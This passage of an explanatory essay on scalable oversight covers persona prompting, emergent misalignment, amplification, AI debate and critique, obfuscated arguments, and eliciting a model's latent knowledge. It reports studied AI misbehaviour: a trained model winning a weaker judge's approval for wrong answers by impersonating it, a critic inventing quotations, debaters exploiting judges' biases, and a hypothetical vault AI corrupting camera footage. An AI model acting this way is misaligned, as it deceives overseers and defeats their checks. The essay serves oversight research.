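|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 40% | 45% | 90% |
| After post-training | 40% | 89% | 90% |

Before post-training, a prompt that establishes the speaker is a doctor doubles the model's accuracy. After post-training, the same prompt raises accuracy by one point, while a layperson's prompt still lowers it by 49 points. Similarly, adding skill to Karvonen's chess models helped mainly when random opening moves had made the players look weak.

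A stronger version of this explanation, that post-training has permanently fixed the speaker, fits the evidence less well. If it were right, prompting the model to play a layperson would make no difference either, but that prompt lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Other low-knowledge prompts lowered accuracy too, but some of them are poor tests of who is speaking. A model that plays a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese may simply be following an instruction to get things wrong.

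Another explanation is that a persona supplies a style and no new knowledge. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers out of five without knowing which prompt had produced them:

| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Accuracy |
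|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 |
| Generic expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 |
| Expert selected for the question | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 |

Models prompted as experts wrote longer answers with more technical terms and caveats, which the judge scored as deeper but less clear. Their accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. The extra caution was more useful in advice about chest pain than in explanations of how interest rates affect inflation. The accuracy scores came from another model, so they are weaker evidence than an exam with known answers, but they agree with the exam results.

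*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an analogy that helps explain both halves of the asymmetry. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the writer may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it herself. A writer can create a character who knows less than she does, but she can't create a chemist who corrects her own mistakes about chemistry, though she can make him look and sound like an expert.

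Zhuang and colleagues add that a model may have a poor grasp of the expert. When they told the smallest Qwen3 model to act as an expert in anatomy, it scored 9 points lower than with no role. A much fuller description of the expert reduced the loss to 4 points but never produced a gain. The language of the prompt can matter too. An expert role written in Khmer reduced Llama 3 8B's MMLU score from 61.1% to 33.3%, although an expert's knowledge doesn't depend on the language used to describe her.

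These explanations can all be partly right, and they have similar consequences for an idealized overseer. If a model has inferred that its judge is careless, a prompt that describes a careful one may recover much of the lost accuracy, but if the model already answers as well as it can, the prompt will mostly change how the answer sounds. That change could do harm, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that an expert persona may lead people to trust a model too much.

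None of these experiments tests whether a prompt can simulate a judge who is better than the people who wrote the exam. The researchers marked every factual answer against a key that humans had prepared. Suppose a persona prompt made a model answer like a superhuman physicist, and it disagreed with the key on five of the 198 GPQA questions because the key was wrong. Its score would fall by 2.5 points, and the study would count this against the prompt. On the other questions, a model that tells the truth would give the same answers as one that says what a well-informed examiner would accept. The results therefore show that it is hard to make a trained model more accurate by telling it that it is an expert, but they cannot show how it would answer questions where no examiner knows the right answer.

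### The speaker that post-training leaves behind

Most people who use a language model never choose a persona, so the default persona is the judge they consult. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes this default as an under-specified "AI assistant" that companies shape during post-training. According to Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, a model first learns to simulate a huge range of characters, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant.

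On this account, a training example shows a model what to say and is also evidence about the sort of character who would say it. Training a model to give wrong medical answers makes it more likely that the Assistant is malicious or sarcastic, and the model may then behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) reports internal features that correspond to misaligned personas, including a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controlled the effect. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

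This makes it harder to predict which judge a model will infer from the labels. An engineer who passes a program that fails on 29 February might not know about leap years, might be in a hurry, or might not care about the people who will use the program. All three kinds of engineer would give the same label, but they would judge a program for a hospital very differently. A model that infers character from labels could copy a vice, such as indifference, that the engineer does not have.

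Developers can sometimes prevent this by changing what a training example implies. A model trained on insecure code does not become broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because a helpful character would also comply. Harris and colleagues' descriptions of flawed evaluators may work similarly, since they give the model a reason for a flattering answer other than the speaker's character.

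A persona can also change without any examples of the Assistant speaking. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training models on third-person stories about human characters can transfer the characters' traits to the Assistant. Stories about patient and fair-minded judges might therefore improve the default judge's character, though they would not teach it facts the writers did not know. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that an Assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may have picked up values nobody intended.

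Post-training may also affect how a model simulates other people. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The model would have to work out a dice probability if the coin landed heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. Asked only to continue the user's sentence, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, it usually favoured the result that led to the task it preferred as an assistant. Before post-training, the same model usually gave each result about 50%.

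Preferences about water supplies don't affect how a coin lands, so the trained model's preferences had distorted its prediction of the flip. The same could happen when a developer asks it what an idealized judge would conclude. If the judge's verdict would conflict with the Assistant's preferences, the prediction might lean towards those preferences, and the developer would have no known correct answer to compare it with. Using the model from before post-training might avoid this, but that model is more likely to write as a layperson.

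Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a trained model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. They think much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no character. In that case, choosing the right persona would not be enough to determine which judge the model simulates.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

A different problem arises if persona conditioning works too well. Hubinger and colleagues ask who a predictor would expect to have played an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 it would have been exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer. By the same inference, a predictor would expect an AI to have written any text that is better than people are likely to write. Even in 2022, one version of GPT-3.5 ended an essay about the future of AI by saying that an AI writer had written it,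 although its post-training may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the existence of a hidden, very capable AI that would certainly produce the text a developer asks for. Whether the model expects a human or an AI author then depends on how likely people are to produce that text:

| Chance that people would write it | Probability that the author is an AI |
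|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

The more a request exceeds human ability, the higher the probability the model assigns to a non-human author. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the AI it simulates may have aims of its own and may have written the text to manipulate the reader. This could happen even if no such AI exists and the model itself is not superhuman. They compare the model to a human researcher who tries her best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. Following her advice would be unwise, even though she is only human.

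This difficulty applies to Burns's truthful superhuman speaker, because the most plausible superhuman speaker is an AI. A list of correct answers shows that the speaker is capable but, like the track record of an AI's hunches, cannot show that it is honest when nobody can check its answers.

How bad this is depends on what the model expects AIs to be like. For a trained assistant, the speaker is an AI from the start, so what matters is which AI the model imagines. When Marks and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", the standard example in stories about AI takeover. Because the opening already implied a secret goal, this is poor evidence that the model had one, but it does suggest that the model fills in an AI's motives from fiction. They also cite an experiment in which adding descriptions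 of well-behaved AIs to the training text made the assistant behave better, while descriptions of malign AIs had the opposite effect. Developers therefore have some influence over which AI the model imagines.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to keep the author human. A developer could describe a world in which AI progress has stalled, for example because a disaster destroyed computer chip factories. This makes a future AI a less likely author, but it cannot rule out an AI that already exists and has faked the evidence. She could remove all AI-written text from the training data, although an AI might still have influenced what people wrote. She could also make her requests gradually more demanding and stop when the answers stop improving, since going further adds risk without adding ability. They conclude that careful prompts might at best produce what some conceivable person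 or group could, and that getting better answers than that would need another method.

Their argument also counts against building a better judge by feeding one simulated person's work to the next. Suppose people would produce each piece of work with a probability of 1 in 100. A chain of three, each relying on the one before, then has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. In the table, this raises the chance of an AI author from 1% to 99%. Running the three separately keeps that chance at 1% for each, but then no simulated person can use what another has found. Even separate runs are safe only in small numbers. If the risks are independent, a developer who collects 100 runs should expect about one to come from an imagined AI.

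## Building an amplified overseer and training on its judgments

A developer can improve an actual judge instead of relying on the model's idea of a better one. She might give a person AI assistants, for example, and then train the model on the verdicts they reach together. The model still learns to predict a judge, but that judge's verdicts are now in the training data.

### Imitating a person with assistants

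One method is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Beth Barnes, who ran early experiments on related methods at OpenAI, explains it to the podcast host Daniel Filan with the question of where to go on holiday. It works like this:

1. A person receives the question together with several copies of a model, M₀, which can answer simple questions about as well as she can. She asks one copy which climates she likes, another what flights cost and another whether her passport is ready. She uses the replies to choose a destination.
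2. Developers record her answers to many such questions and train a new model, M₁, to give the same answers without her.
3. The person receives harder questions, with copies of M₁ as assistants. To plan a year of travel, she can ask M₁ where to go each month, because M₁ has learned to do the work of a person with assistants.
4. Developers train M₂ on her new answers, and the process repeats.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers questions with access to a model M. Each new model imitates Amp of the previous one. If the person always asks five sub-questions, M₁ stands in for 6 people, M₂ for 31, M₃ for 156 and M₄ for 781, which is the size of the finite tree of workers described earlier. Yet each training label needs only one person and five replies from a model. The process would approach HCH if the rounds continued forever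 and every imitation were perfect. In practice, M₁'s mistakes can enter the answers that M₂ learns from. When OpenAI announced the method in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), researchers had tried it only on simple algorithmic problems.

### Judging a debate or a critique

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI agents argue before a human judge, who picks the winner. In Barnes's version of the holiday question, one copy of a model recommends a destination, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't be ready in time. The first replies that a faster passport service costs less than the extra fare to the destination the other copy chose, so the judge only has to compare two prices.

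A debate through the tree of 781 workers would visit one worker at each of its five levels, because the debaters choose which point to dispute next. Barnes warns that a single transcript proves little. The judge can trust the undisputed claims only if the opponent would have disputed a false one, so developers have to train the debaters over many debates. Developers can also train another model to imitate the judge's decisions, so nobody has to read every transcript.

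A critique is a shorter form of the same idea. One model answers, another points out flaws, and the judge decides.

### What an assisted judge's labels teach

An amplified overseer makes the argument's first premise much easier to satisfy. Training on the hurried engineer's labels did not push the model towards predicting a more careful engineer's judgments. If an AI reviewer shows her every fault that appears on 29 February, she will label those programs "faulty", and training on her labels will favour predicting the better judge. The developer can also test the model's predictions against new verdicts from the same procedure.

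But Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes applies to any procedure that supplies the labels. If the engineer and the AI reviewer both miss flaws in the processor, a capable model will learn to miss them too. The reviewer may also add new mistakes. Suppose it often reports a nonexistent fault in programs that use an unfamiliar library, and the engineer believes it. The model will then learn to reject working programs that she would have approved on her own.

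In a proposal by Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023), a human H splits up a task and gives the parts to a language model W, a combination Radhakrishnan calls Amp(H, W). Developers then train a stronger model on the results, adding noise to the labels in the hope that the model learns "something more robust" than a simulation of H and W.

The engineer's 1,000 labels show why this might work. Her 50 mistakes about 29 February gave the hypothesis "actual engineer" an advantage of 286 bits, while a description of her blind spot cost only 192. Now suppose that the developer flips each label with a probability of 20%. About 200 labels will disagree with the engineer's own verdicts, and about 230 with the idealized ones. If *h*(*p*) is the average number of bits needed to encode whether someone flipped a label, when the chance of a flip is *p*, the advantage of "actual engineer" falls to:

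1,000 × (*h*(0.23) − *h*(0.20)) ≈ 778 − 722 = 56 bits

It now takes fewer bits to treat the mistakes as noise than to describe the blind spot. But with 10,000 labels, the advantage of describing the blind spot would be about 560 bits, enough to make that the shorter option again. Noise also leaves the incentives unchanged. Most programs that fail on 29 February are still labeled "correct", so giving that answer still earns the highest reward. Burns and colleagues' test with added random errors is consistent with this, since the student seemed to remove only the added noise.

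Radhakrishnan also suggests letting a rater read a model's critiques of two answers, choose the better answer and state her confidence. Developers would then train only on the choices she was sure of. Radhakrishnan regards improving overseers and improving generalization from weak overseers as one research problem, but expects better overseers to be the more reliable remedy if a model deliberately misbehaves where it thinks nobody can check. Developers can prepare for such misbehavior by asking a separate team to build models designed to defeat the procedure.

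Jan Leike, who worked on the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI, lists eight combinations in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. "Scalable oversight" means methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. For example, developers could collect human verdicts on debates and use weak-to-strong methods to train their most capable model to extend those verdicts to new debates. They could also use assisted judges wherever that works, and rely on generalization only for tasks that nobody can judge even with help.

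Leike dislikes depending on generalization alone, because developers would be taking a "leap of faith" on questions they can't check. A superhuman model would probably recognise those questions, so they would be a natural place for it to turn against its developers. Leike would still use generalization as a check. Developers could train a model with assisted judges, then see whether a second model, trained on human labels with weak-to-strong methods, approves of its answers.

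### How much assistance improves judges

These plans need assistance that makes judges more accurate. The most encouraging early evidence came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. AI debaters could read the story, and a tool confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

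| Help the judge received | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

When the researchers made the AI advocates more persuasive, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. This supports the hope that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood when an opponent is present.

However, the judges gained a lot of evidence as well as help with their reasoning. A debater who quotes the right passage is like someone handing the loan officer the casino's signed order. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrank in studies where judges could see the passage.

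The comparison was also rather easy to beat, because the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time, and people don't usually consult advisers like that. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues used a fairer comparison called open consultancy, in which the AI argues for whichever answer it chooses. In two experiments, people with extra assistance did no better overall than people who simply consulted the model. The researchers knew of no public test in which human judges using a special procedure had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. Their reanalysis of earlier work suggests that human judges had often succeeded partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

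A larger trial found that debate helped, but it does not settle that comparison. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%, no better than guessing. But the consultant had to argue for an assigned statement, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

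The best human results came from combining separate verdicts. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges in a group vote, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Individual verdicts were also more accurate when judges were more confident, which supports Radhakrishnan's suggestion. In a larger pool of participants, judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, and 75% of the time when they gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of the verdicts were that confident, so a developer who kept only those would have to discard most of her labels.

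AI judges gained less from debate. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. The accuracy of most other models did not change significantly when they judged without an assigned belief. Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and prompted some of the copies to hold false beliefs. When the copies had to discuss the debate and agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The fall came mainly from panels in which two of the three copies had been given the correct belief, where accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. An amplified overseer built from many copies of one model may therefore need a way to keep the copies from persuading one another too easily.

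Elasky and colleagues give a more specific account of when AI judges benefit. Their judges had to decide whether a stronger model's answer to a coding problem or visual puzzle was correct. A critic, free to agree or disagree, then assessed the answer. Compared with open consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and made no significant difference in the other two. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal importance to recognising correct and incorrect answers.)

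The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

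Having AIs argue against each other may not suit every judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI consultants worked through their disagreements step by step and gave the judge their consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% on average but slightly worsened that of two stronger judges.

### When assistance misleads

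*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether debaters can exploit human biases. In the study, 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and tried to identify the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a known bias, such as the tendency to trust longer answers. The rhetoric moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used it.

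Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The effect of rhetoric might be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Still, a model could easily learn to predict such errors, because the transcript shows the speaking order and the style of argument.

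Training can make these weaknesses matter more. Suppose a judge catches 95% of a model's flawed answers at the start of training. If the model then learns to make only the kinds of mistake the judge misses, the judge's catch rate will fall to zero. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

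Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind observed this with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its solutions. Without a critic, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic.

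The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic as well, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy held up as training continued, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop.

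The critic behaved worse than these figures suggest. In early tests without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which persuaded the judge. Even with a limit, it learned to bluff a weakened judge by inventing quotations. The researchers had asked it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it got more reward for objecting. The solutions improved anyway, perhaps because correct maths was still the easiest to defend. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge might find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when a question has no definite answer.

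### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even an unbiased judge might be unable to find the flaw in a long argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two enormous primes. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors because it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number has factors, but the test doesn't reveal them, and no known practical method can find them. She can therefore only reply that at least one of the two claims is false and she doesn't know which. Her opponent can say the same about the steps in her proof that the test works. Barnes and Christiano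 think a judge could learn to reject this particular trick, but they found arguments about physics that were harder to tell from honest ones.

Suppose a dishonest argument has 10,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will miss the error 99% of the time, and the steps she checked will all be correct, as they would be in an honest argument. Checking every step may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's reasoning can be short in the AI's own terms but far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. Amplification has the same difficulty, because a person who combines thousands of sub-answers may not know which one is false.

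Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or if it would survive several flaws. They think many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. Barnes later told Filan that they had not firmly established the problem by experiment, but that it made debate look much less powerful than they had hoped.

### Estimating where the errors are

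Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. A second AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find a flaw. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a human can judge one. The prover gets a larger reward for exposing larger errors, and is penalized if it gets their direction wrong.

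Suppose the prover splits a false argument into ten claims, only one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can say that each is 90% likely to be true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the error again at the next level, the estimate there will be off by about one point. Because the prover can't find the flaw, it can no longer gain much by obfuscating the argument.

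Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward without using vastly more computation than the prover. But the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of claims at each level, since each extra claim multiplies the bound in the proof by about eight. The prover therefore has to divide an argument into only a few parts at a time.

For an honest prover to win, two further conditions must hold. The prover must be able to answer every smaller question its argument raises, a condition the researchers call provability. This could fail if the model relies on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training but that it can't break down into reasons. The argument must also be stable. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting answer has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

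For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the majority, and ρ is 4. In a proof with ten essential steps, a 1% doubt about each step could create a 10% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 10. A careful estimator may cause a correct argument of this kind to be rejected by giving each step a slightly low probability. Unstable arguments therefore make the method less useful but not less safe, since it will reject some true claims instead of accepting false ones. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition and the theorem.

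### Mistakes in the judge's own answers

Prover-estimator debate still treats the human's final answer as correct. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) considers what to do if that answer is wrong. The proposal assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The debater who attacks a claim may overrule the human on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the defender would win only with an argument that survived any errors within the limit. If ε is 1%, an argument that rests on a single human answer would usually fail, but one with many independent supports might succeed.

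The fraction of questions a judge gets wrong depends on which questions we count. A judge might be wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask her, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards that 1%. She would then be wrong every time, even though the 1% figure was accurate for the questions people normally ask.

Measuring errors over a very broad set of questions causes the opposite problem. If only one question in 1,000 concerns the SmartVault, a debater who may overrule 1% of answers could overrule every answer about it, including honest answers about the diamond. One commenter raised a similar objection using questions about whether a computer program will ever stop.

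Another objection is that nobody can measure ε on questions whose true answers are unknown. In reply, one could give a sample of the questions to larger teams with more time and expertise, and see how often they disagree with the judge. This would reveal mistakes that more work can correct, but not mistakes the teams share with her. One could also raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the arguments can tolerate, but not how much error the judge makes.

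## Why a better-informed overseer can still be wrong about facts

Christiano and colleagues generously assume that every method of assisting a judge works perfectly: debaters never get away with a lie, someone finds the flaw in every long argument, and the judge makes no mistakes of her own. They argue that she could still be wrong about whether the diamond is in the vault, because the AI may have learned facts that neither she nor her assistants understand.

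The argument takes the form of a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training could still produce a human simulator. The situation has to be possible but needn't be likely. The builder then proposes using labels from a better-informed judge, and the breaker looks for a human simulator that fits the new labels.

One of their examples is an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that people don't know. The AI might turn the vault's lights and fans on and off in a rhythm that looks harmless but corrupts the camera's memory, so the camera keeps showing the diamond after a robber has taken it. As in the original example, the predictor knows about the tampering.

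### Labels from the person who operated the vault

The builder's first improvement is to have a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result herself. She knows what she did, so her labels can be correct even when the footage misleads everyone else.

Suppose people could find 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of any of them, and concludes that nothing happened. If observers check three weaknesses at random, only 3% of them will check number 9. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer will therefore get most of these examples wrong, and training will push the model away from simulating one.

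But training may not produce the direct translator. The reporter could instead simulate a tireless observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This observer uses only human concepts, but she reasons from them as thoroughly as the model's computing power allows. She misses one of the operator's tricks only when the predictor has missed it too. The direct translator also gives the wrong answer in those cases, so the two reporters fit the labels equally well.

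The tireless observer doesn't catch the transistor attack, because it isn't among the 100 weaknesses. The operator can't provide an example of it either, except by accident. If she happened to switch the lights in the right rhythm, she would be as surprised by the result as any observer. Using many operators helps if they know about different weaknesses, since each can label the cases she understands, but it doesn't help with a weakness that none of them understands.

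### Labels from people taught by AI assistants

The builder could next teach people more about the world by using AI assistants to propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. If the assistants discover the transistor effect, the operator can learn about it, stage attacks that use it, and label them correctly. A simulator limited to what people knew before will fail on those examples.

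The simulator that replaces it reasons from the best account of the world that human scientists, with AI help, can produce on the developer's budget. It catches the transistor attack only if the AI assistants discover the effect before that budget runs out.

The vault's AI could know physics that a team of AI scientists doesn't, because it learns differently. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, whether or not anyone could explain what the adjustments mean. Science ordinarily progresses through ideas that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why both methods should need the same resources to reach the same knowledge. They give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might take far fewer resources than training a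 model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

They present this only as plausible. Someone could refute the argument by showing that people with AI assistants can learn anything gradient descent can learn, with similar resources.

Cost matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the same AI without safeguards. Suppose it costs $100 million to train the vault's AI and $10 billion to explain everything it has learned. A developer who can spend an extra 10% on safety has $10 million, a thousandth of what she needs. If she paid the full amount, a competitor could train a vault's AI without the explanations for about a hundredth of the price.

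Without this limit, the objection is much weaker, because enough science might eventually uncover every effect the AI could exploit. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that if people used AI to help train better AI, and repeated this over a long process, a judge at the end might answer every question correctly. It adds that nobody has yet shown this.

A developer without such a judge might try to extrapolate from weaker ones. She could collect verdicts from a judge H(1) who has an hour, H(2) who has a day, and so on up to H(N), the best judge available, and hope that the model extrapolates to the truth. But the model might instead learn to simulate some later judge, H(M), who is better than anyone in the data and still misses the transistor attack. If simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than translating directly, nothing in training favours the direct translator.

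Labeling each judge's verdicts with her number would force the model to learn how the judges differ. But the Alignment Research Center warns that the most likely explanation for a number never seen in training may be that someone made a mistake.

### Labels from people given the best predictive model

If gradient descent can find facts that science can't afford to look for, perhaps people can use it to improve their own picture of the world. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, which Christiano and colleagues describe as speculative. It searches for the change *z* to people's beliefs that maximizes:

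log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The first term measures how plausible people find the change. The second measures how well they would predict past results *y* from situations *x* if they accepted it. A model learns to imitate how people with AI assistants would make these predictions, so a computer can test far more changes than people could.

The search could uncover the transistor effect. Suppose people think there is only one chance in a million that a certain rhythm of lights corrupts the camera's memory. The idea then starts with a plausibility penalty of about 20 bits. But in the records, the rhythm occurred four times, and a memory fault followed each time. People who accept the idea would have given each fault a probability of 90%, and people who reject it would have given each one 1%. The idea therefore gains about 6.5 bits per fault, or 26 in total, which exceeds the penalty,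 so the search accepts it. Someone who has adopted the idea can then stage the attack and label it correctly, even if no scientist had ever thought of it.

The breaker responds by pointing to ontology mismatch. The builder hopes that the search will add facts about transistors without changing familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". But the picture of the world that makes the best predictions may not contain those concepts. It may also keep the words but change what they refer to, which could be worse if nobody notices. The judge might then be able to predict every pixel of the footage but not say whether the diamond is in the vault.

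Christiano and colleagues compare the better-informed overseer to someone who receives the computer code for a simulation of our universe. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code, but people who could watch it run might work out within a few years which parts correspond to everyday objects. The correct match might be obvious once they found it, but nobody has a general procedure for recognising it. If developers train a reporter to give answers that seem right to people, they may get another human simulator, one that reasons from the best picture of the world that people can understand.

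This table shows how the judges compare:

| Who supplies the labels | Simulator the labels rule out | Simulator that still fits | Does the judge catch the transistor attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who watches the footage | None | An ordinary observer | No |
| The person who operated the vault | An ordinary observer | An observer who checks every weakness people could think of | No |
| People taught by AI assistants | One limited to earlier human knowledge | One who knows all the science the budget allows | Only if the assistants discover the effect in time |
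| People given the best predictive model | One limited to the science the budget allows | One who uses the best model people can understand | Only if she can still tell what "diamond" refers to |

An AI can sometimes give people useful answers even when its concepts don't exactly match theirs. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that represents viruses instead. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the people ask whether miasma was present. If the guests caught flu from one another, "yes" is a reasonable answer, because "miasma" refers to whatever usually makes people fall ill together. If a terrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, "yes" is wrong, although the believers might still conclude from the ten cases that miasma was present. The AI can answer correctly in both cases without explaining viruses.

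The transistor attack may also be easier to deal with than the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues most. They think an AI's understanding of physics is unlikely to differ deeply from ours, and that science would be unusually good at closing such a gap. They are more concerned about messy differences, where an AI relies on a tangle of correlations and shortcuts that people have no words for.

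### Whether models lack human concepts in practice

A model can predict something extremely well without using the concepts that people would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the movements of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then trained it further to report the gravitational force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to:

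*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the formula that best fitted the network's answers was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The researchers tried five samples and got a different formula each time.

This looks like a small-scale ontology mismatch, though the test may have been harsh. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so training would have done little to make the network learn the mass, yet calculating the force requires it.

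Training choices also seem to explain much of the failure. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for nearby positions, and it learned this only roughly. They used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training examples to help the network cope with its own small errors. The new network fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done, when it was given a long stretch of a planet's past, but it came to represent Newton's forces when it was given only the most recent positions.

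Developers can therefore influence which concepts a model learns. Liu and colleagues made quite general changes that didn't build in the law of gravity. But they could tell they had succeeded because they already knew Newton's law, and nobody could run the same check for an unknown fact about transistors.

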